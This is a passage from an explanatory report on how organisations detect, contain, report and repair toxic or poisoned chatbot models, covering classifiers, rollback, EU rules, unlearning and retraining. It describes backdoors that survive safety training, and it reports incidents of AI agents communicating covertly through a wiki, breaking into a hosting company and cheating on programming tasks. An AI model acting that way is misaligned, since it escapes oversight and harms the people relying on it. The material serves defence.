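| Sent each day | 1,000 | 999,000 |
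| Flagged | 700 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 994,005 |

Only 12% of the flagged replies are toxic. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 47 hours of staff time a day. Automatically blocking every flagged reply would stop 700 toxic replies but also 5,000 harmless ones, which may be acceptable for a shop. Staff should also read a random sample of unflagged replies, because the 300 toxic replies that got through are probably of a kind the classifier regularly misses.

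Toxicity classifiers are weakest on dangerous advice in polite language. To catch such advice, Alber and colleagues built a program that picks out the medical terms in a reply and looks up the claimed relationship in a knowledge graph. The graph stores validated biomedical facts as links between items, for example between a drug and the disease it treats. The program runs on consumer hardware, works with any model and screens text in nearly real time. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of harmful content, and about 80% of the content it flagged was harmful.

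That precision would fall in a real service. If half the text in the simulation was harmful, the program must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless half. At that rate, in a service where 1% of replies are harmful, only about 4% of the replies it flagged would be harmful. The program might still be worth using on the few replies that mention a dose. Such a check only works for subjects with a reliable database, and it can't detect that a reply ignores a user's distress.

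A classifier with poor precision can still reveal a change in the toxicity rate, because it raises roughly the same number of false alarms each day. In the example, it raises about 5,700 alarms a day, and chance alone would move that number by about 75. If the toxicity rate doubled to 0.2%, it would raise about 700 more a day. Real traffic varies more than chance alone would predict, because people write differently on workdays and holidays, so comparing each day with similar earlier days is safer.

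An overall alarm rate can hide a fault that affects one subject. Suppose 1% of replies concern glazes, and the toxicity rate on that subject jumps from 0.1% to 5%. Total alarms rise by only 6%, but alarms about glazes rise from 57 a day to nearly 400. Companies should track the rate by topic, language and type of customer, and set thresholds that account for the number of categories. If a company checks 200 categories daily and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about two false alarms a day.

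Tracking by user group is more delicate because many deployers don't know who their users are and shouldn't guess from their writing. They can instead send the chatbot the same questions in several dialects and compare the replies, as Abbas and colleagues did. People need to read some of these replies to catch politely worded stereotypes.

The company can compare versions the same way, by sending each of a fixed set of prompts several times to the old version and the new, and reading every reply that got worse. The set should include angry and distressed messages, because poisoned chatbots rarely abused polite users in the experiments. It should also include prompts from past incidents and the subjects and formats that appear in the fine-tuning data, where Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that the standard questions missed. Some of the prompts should stay secret and change over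 time, or developers may tune the model to pass. A deployer should also rerun the set on a schedule, because a provider can change a model without announcing it.

User complaints can reveal abusive replies that the classifier and the fixed prompts miss, provided that users can report a reply in the chat window and a person reads the report. One strange complaint may be the only sign of a backdoor. Staff can resend the exact text that reached the model and, if the abusive reply recurs, delete parts of the text one at a time until the abuse stops. The last version that still produced abuse probably contains the trigger, or enough of it to work.

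## What can an organisation do once its model produces toxic output?

An organisation whose chatbot has started producing abusive output has to stop that output from reaching people, then fix the cause. It can usually do the first within hours, even without knowing the cause. The fix can take weeks, and it fails if the organisation has misjudged the cause.

### Containing the damage

The times in this table are rough, and they apply only if the organisation built the switches and kept the old versions before anything went wrong.

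| Step | What it stops | What it misses | Speed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the channel or feature | All new replies there | Other products on the same model, and replies already sent | Minutes | Deployer or provider |
| Copy logs, settings and data | Nothing, but later steps depend on it | Anything nobody was recording | Minutes to hours | Each for its own records |
| Block toxic replies with a filter | Most open abuse | Polite but dangerous advice | Minutes if installed, otherwise days | Deployer or provider |
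| Correct the system prompt | Abuse caused by instructions | Faults in the weights | Minutes, plus testing | Deployer for its own prompt |
| Roll back to an earlier model | Faults newer than that model | Older poison, bad documents, stored notes | Minutes to a day | Provider, or a deployer that still has access to the old version |
| Stop learning from users | Further poisoning | What the model has already learned | Immediate | Whoever trains the model |

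Switching the model off stops the toxic output whatever the cause, so the main risk is delay. Tay and the faulty Grok update of July 2025 each ran for about 16 hours. A company should decide beforehand who may shut the chatbot down at any hour without asking for approval. It should also list every product that uses the same model, because closing a shop's chat window does not stop the same model from drafting its e-mails. Some users may be in distress when the service disappears, so the closing notice should give a human contact and, where relevant, a crisis line.

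Before anyone edits the prompt or swaps the model, staff need to copy the exact text the model received, including instructions, retrieved documents and stored notes, along with the model's version, settings and reply. They should also copy public posts before deleting them. An organisation that rents its model should ask the provider in writing to keep the version that produced the toxic output.

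A filter is much more useful during an incident than in ordinary monitoring, because toxic replies are more common. Suppose 5% of 10,000 daily replies are toxic, and a classifier catches 70% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It blocks 350 toxic replies and about 48 harmless ones, so 88% of the blocked replies are toxic. If only 0.1% of all replies were toxic, that share would be 12%. Automatic blocking therefore makes sense during an incident, though 150 toxic replies a day still get through. The company should also delete blocked replies from the conversation history so that they don't influence later ones.

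Correcting the prompt fixes toxic output only if the prompt caused it. When Li and colleagues instructed their 4chan-trained model to be respectful, it became less toxic, but more than half of the toxicity remained. A new prompt can also hide a fault in the weights. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only when the instructions asked for a certain format, so a company that happened to drop that format would stop seeing the problem without having fixed the model.

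To be able to roll back a model, a company should save its weights together with its prompt, filter settings and document store, because the old model may behave differently with newer versions of these. The company also has to choose how far back to go. The date of the first complaint is a poor guide, since a backdoor can lie unused for months. If the company has 16 saved versions and a message that reliably triggers the toxic output, it can test the middle version, discard the half where the fault cannot have begun, and repeat. This finds the first bad version in four tests, as long as the fault stayed in the model once it appeared. When toxic replies are rare, each test needs hundreds of replies.

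The chatbot should still not learn from users after the service reopens. Conversations from the incident are especially bad training data, because news of an abusive chatbot attracts trolls and ordinary customers answer abuse angrily. In the retraining scheme that Weeks and colleagues studied, those angry messages would become the replies the chatbot learns to imitate. The company should leave all conversations from that period out of future training, and freeze user ratings and stored notes too.

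### Who has to be told

Most toxic output triggers no legal duty to report an AI incident. The strictest EU rule requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report any "serious incident". This includes death, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discriminatory output from a hiring system could therefore count, but an insult from a shopping assistant would not.

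artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days after a death, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, which is another reason to work on a copy.

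This duty probably has no practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay that the European Commission had proposed. It postpones three sections of the AI Act, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk, to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in another chapter, but the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems, so the article covers few systems until the classification rules apply.

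Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", already have a separate duty to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the July amendment did not delay this duty. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

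It is unsettled how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about agents that had used a German developers' wiki as a noticeboard for weeks (EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*). But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, and that the law isn't entirely clear about the threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that a third incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into part of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. None of the three involved abusive replies. A death caused by a poisoned model's medical advice would clearly be reportable, but it is unclear whether a model that insulted a hundred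 thousand people would meet the threshold.

US state laws set a higher threshold for reporting. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. According to the Institute for Law & AI, three of the four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. California's law, in force since January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report. Data-protection law may matter more to a small deployer. If a chatbot reveals customers' personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation usually gives the company 72 hours to notify the regulator.

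One EU rule requires more than reporting. Since December 2, 2026, the amended AI Act has banned putting AI systems on the market if they lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under the amended Act, providers are also expected to correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. If poisoning stopped an image model from refusing such requests, its provider would therefore have to repair the safeguards, even if someone else had corrupted the data.

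Official guidance on how to respond is mostly general. The European Commission published a draft guide to Article 73 of the AI Act, with examples and a reporting form, in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but it had still not been published that summer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In the US, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations decide in advance who is responsible for overriding or deactivating a system that misbehaves, and that they tell the people affected about incidents. NIST updated its general advice on cyber incidents in April 2025, but that advice contains little about models that have to be retrained.

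### Does a prompt apology help?

There is little direct evidence about chatbots. In Srinivasan and Abi's experiment with an offensive advertisement, every participant read that the company had apologised, so the study could not measure the apology's effect. The share-price research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite covered companies that had disclosed a risk before an incident, not companies that quickly admitted an incident afterwards.

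Evidence from other fields on whether admitting fault helps is mixed. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation in 2001. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75, though claims were also falling elsewhere in the state. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, found that apologising repaired trust better than denial when people saw a failure of competence, but worse when they saw a failure of integrity. If the same holds for AI companies, an apology would help more after a botched update than after a company had knowingly loosened its safeguards.

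The better argument for speed is that a prompt warning can protect users. A customer who has received wrong advice about which glazes are safe to drink from can still throw the cup away if the shop writes to them that day. A warning can't undo an insult in the same way, and the shop gains little by describing the insult to customers who never saw it.

### Re-aligning a model with good examples

If the fault is in the weights, containment only buys time. The easiest case to repair so far is emergent misalignment.

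Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then fine-tuned it again on good examples. After 35 training steps of four examples each, the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% (a single ambiguous reply) with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. The paper gives the number of good examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the 6,000 insecure ones.

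The health result is more surprising, because health advice does not contradict insecure code. It does fit the persona explanation. If the bad data mainly made the model take on a harmful character, a few examples of a decent assistant may be enough to bring back the usual one. But the model re-trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one re-trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of harmful behaviour, while good data from the same field also reverses what the bad data taught. The teapot shop would therefore do better to use correct answers about glazes if its bad data was about glazes.

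On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The researchers warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment. Standard questions also missed much of the harm in Dubiński and colleagues' models, so a company that re-aligns a model this way has to test it on the subjects and formats of the original bad data, because the model may only have learned to behave well in ordinary conversation.

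### Re-aligning a model by steering

Vetter and colleagues changed the models' activations instead of their weights. They either turned down a feature that had caused misalignment or turned up one that the bad fine-tuning had suppressed. Turning up suppressed features had these effects on models trained on bad medical advice:

| Model | Feature turned up | Misaligned replies before | Misaligned replies after |
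|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

The test used eight questions with 30 replies each, so Llama's 1.7% is four replies out of 240. In most cases the same feature also helped models trained on bad legal or security advice, though security remained difficult.

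Steering Qwen and Gemma 2 by turning down the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably remove it, so a company has to find the right feature by trial. It also did not reduce the share of incoherent replies. Steering leaves the bad fine-tuning in the weights, so the harm can return as soon as someone runs the model without the adjustment. The method also requires the model's weights and a feature dictionary for it, which excludes almost every deployer that rents its model.

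### Backdoors and safety training

Training on good examples easily fixes emergent misalignment because the harm shows up on ordinary questions, where each good answer counteracts it. A backdoor stays hidden on ordinary questions, so safety training has little to correct.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that backdoors can survive safety training. The researchers planted backdoors in models, including some that wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the next. They then applied three standard methods of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding good replies, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and developers train it away. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. After adversarial training, the models stopped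 misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still did so when the real trigger appeared. The training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, and a company could easily have mistaken the result for a cure.

The study did not show how likely such a backdoor is to arise in practice, and later results are more mixed. Hu and colleagues' command backdoor survived every training stage, while clean training weakened or switched off harmful backdoors in Llama and Qwen3 models. A company that doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether training has left its model's backdoor intact, weakened it or switched it off.

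A related problem can arise without an attacker. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become broadly misaligned. After safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. The safety data had not covered agent work, which acted much like the trigger in a poisoned model. More varied safety training helped.

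Once staff know the trigger, they can retrain the model on examples that pair it with a civil reply. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, such examples weakened a planted behaviour quickly but did not always remove it. Part of a trigger, or an altered version of it, often still works, so both the examples and the tests afterwards should include variations. A filter that catches the trigger in users' messages is a sensible second safeguard.

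### Unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as though it had never trained on certain samples, without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method adjusts the weights to raise the penalty −log *p* on each poisoned reply, whereas training lowers it. This can make a planted insult as unlikely as it was before the poisoning. But the model may have learned to be insulting in general and still produce other insults, and raising the penalty too far damages its ordinary replies.

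In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several faster substitutes for retraining, using image classifiers and a small language model that judged film reviews. None of them reliably removed the poison, even with ample computing power and a list of the poisoned samples. The researchers suggested that poisoned samples may move the weights further than ordinary ones do, and may move them in directions that clean data barely affects, in which case further training on clean data would not move the weights back.

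*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), by Goel and colleagues, examined the more realistic case in which a company finds only some of the bad samples. In its image experiments, most unlearning methods worked only when nearly all the bad samples had been found. The same was true of retraining from scratch without the samples that had been found. One method had limited success when only a small portion had been found.

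Newer methods look more durable but need more computing. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first made a model suppress some knowledge, then partly scrambled the weights of a copy and trained it to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The copy resisted attempts to bring the knowledge back about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing. They tested the method on skills and knowledge, not on poison. It might remove a backdoor, since outputs produced without the trigger would give the copy little to learn it from. But it could fail against a general change of character, because models can pick up violent tendencies from another model's innocent-looking data.

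### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

The dependable repair is to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from before the model trained on the poisoned data, remove that data and repeat the training from there. This requires the checkpoint, the later training data, a record of where each part of that data came from and the order in which it was used, and the training code and settings.

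If a fraction *c* of pretraining was complete at the last clean checkpoint, the provider has to repeat the remaining 1 − *c*, followed by all the fine-tuning, safety training and testing. Restarting from that checkpoint saves most of the pretraining cost if the poisoned documents arrived in one block near the end, but almost none if they were scattered at random. The first of *n* randomly placed documents appears on average 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) of the way through, so with 250 poisoned documents the last clean checkpoint is about 0.4% of the way in. Repeating nearly all the training of a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

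Poisoned fine-tuning data is far quicker to deal with, because the clean checkpoint is the model as it was before fine-tuning. Going by Cheruvu and colleagues' timings, fine-tuning on the shop's data would take little more than an hour, so a small shop can repeat it several times.

The repair fails when the company doesn't find enough of the poison, since the same data teaches the same lesson again. Suppose the shop's 20,000 conversations contain 100 that plant a backdoor. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results gives these success rates for the backdoor after the shop removes what it has found and retrains:

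| Poisoned conversations found | Left in the data | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 86% |
| 60 | 40 | 84% |
| 80 | 20 | 53% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% |

Finding 60% of the poisoned examples does almost nothing to stop a backdoor. The exact figures depend on a formula that may not fit other models, but the general pattern holds because a backdoor needs so few examples. Partial removal helps more against indiscriminate poisoning, because its effect grew gradually with the poisoned share in the conversation experiments.

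Using the provenance record to drop everything from a suspect source is therefore safer than removing samples one by one. If staff cannot identify a source, they can drop all the data added since the last model version that behaved well. Either choice also removes good text, but a shop with 20,000 conversations can usually spare it.

### A decision path for a deployer

1. Close the channel, copy the logs and settings, and ask the provider to keep the current model version.
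2. Write to anyone who received dangerous advice. Check whether the incident involved personal data or a regulated use, and start any reporting clock from the day staff learned of it.
3. Resend the messages that drew the abuse, first with the full original context and then with a plain prompt and no memory or documents.
4. If the abuse stops with the plain set-up, repair the instruction, document or note responsible, rerun the same messages and reopen with a filter. Keep a record of the old set-up, because the weights may have contributed.
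5. If it continues and the company fine-tuned the model, send the same messages to the original model. If that one behaves well, the company's own data is the likely cause. Return to the original, remove the suspect source, replace toxic replies with safe ones, add safety examples and fine-tune again.
6. If the original model is abusive too, move to an older version or another provider's model and send the provider the evidence.
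7. If nobody can reproduce the abuse, reopen only with a filter and human review of flagged replies, and treat any repeat as a possible backdoor.

### A decision path for a provider

1. Contain the fault in every product that uses the model, and tell deployers which versions are affected so that they can act too.
2. Copy the weights, data and logs before changing anything. Check the duty to report to the EU's AI Office if the model is one of the most capable.
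3. Find the first bad version, roll back to the one before it, and list everything that changed between the two.
4. If the cause is fine-tuning data from a known source, retrain from the checkpoint before that stage without the source.
5. If the model is harmful on ordinary questions after training on narrow bad data, a few hundred good examples may be enough for a quick repair. Include the original subject, and test the formats in which the bad data appeared.
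6. If there is a known trigger, train against it and its variants, and filter it from users' messages. Don't call the model clean on the strength of the old trigger failing once.
7. If the poison is in pretraining data and arrived in a block, retrain from the last checkpoint before it. If it was scattered, compare the cost of a new run with the harm that could result while filters and counter-training hold, and remove the data before training the next model in any case.
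8. If nobody can identify the poisoned data, keep the older version in service. Retraining on the same files would probably bring the fault back, and safety training alone could hide it.
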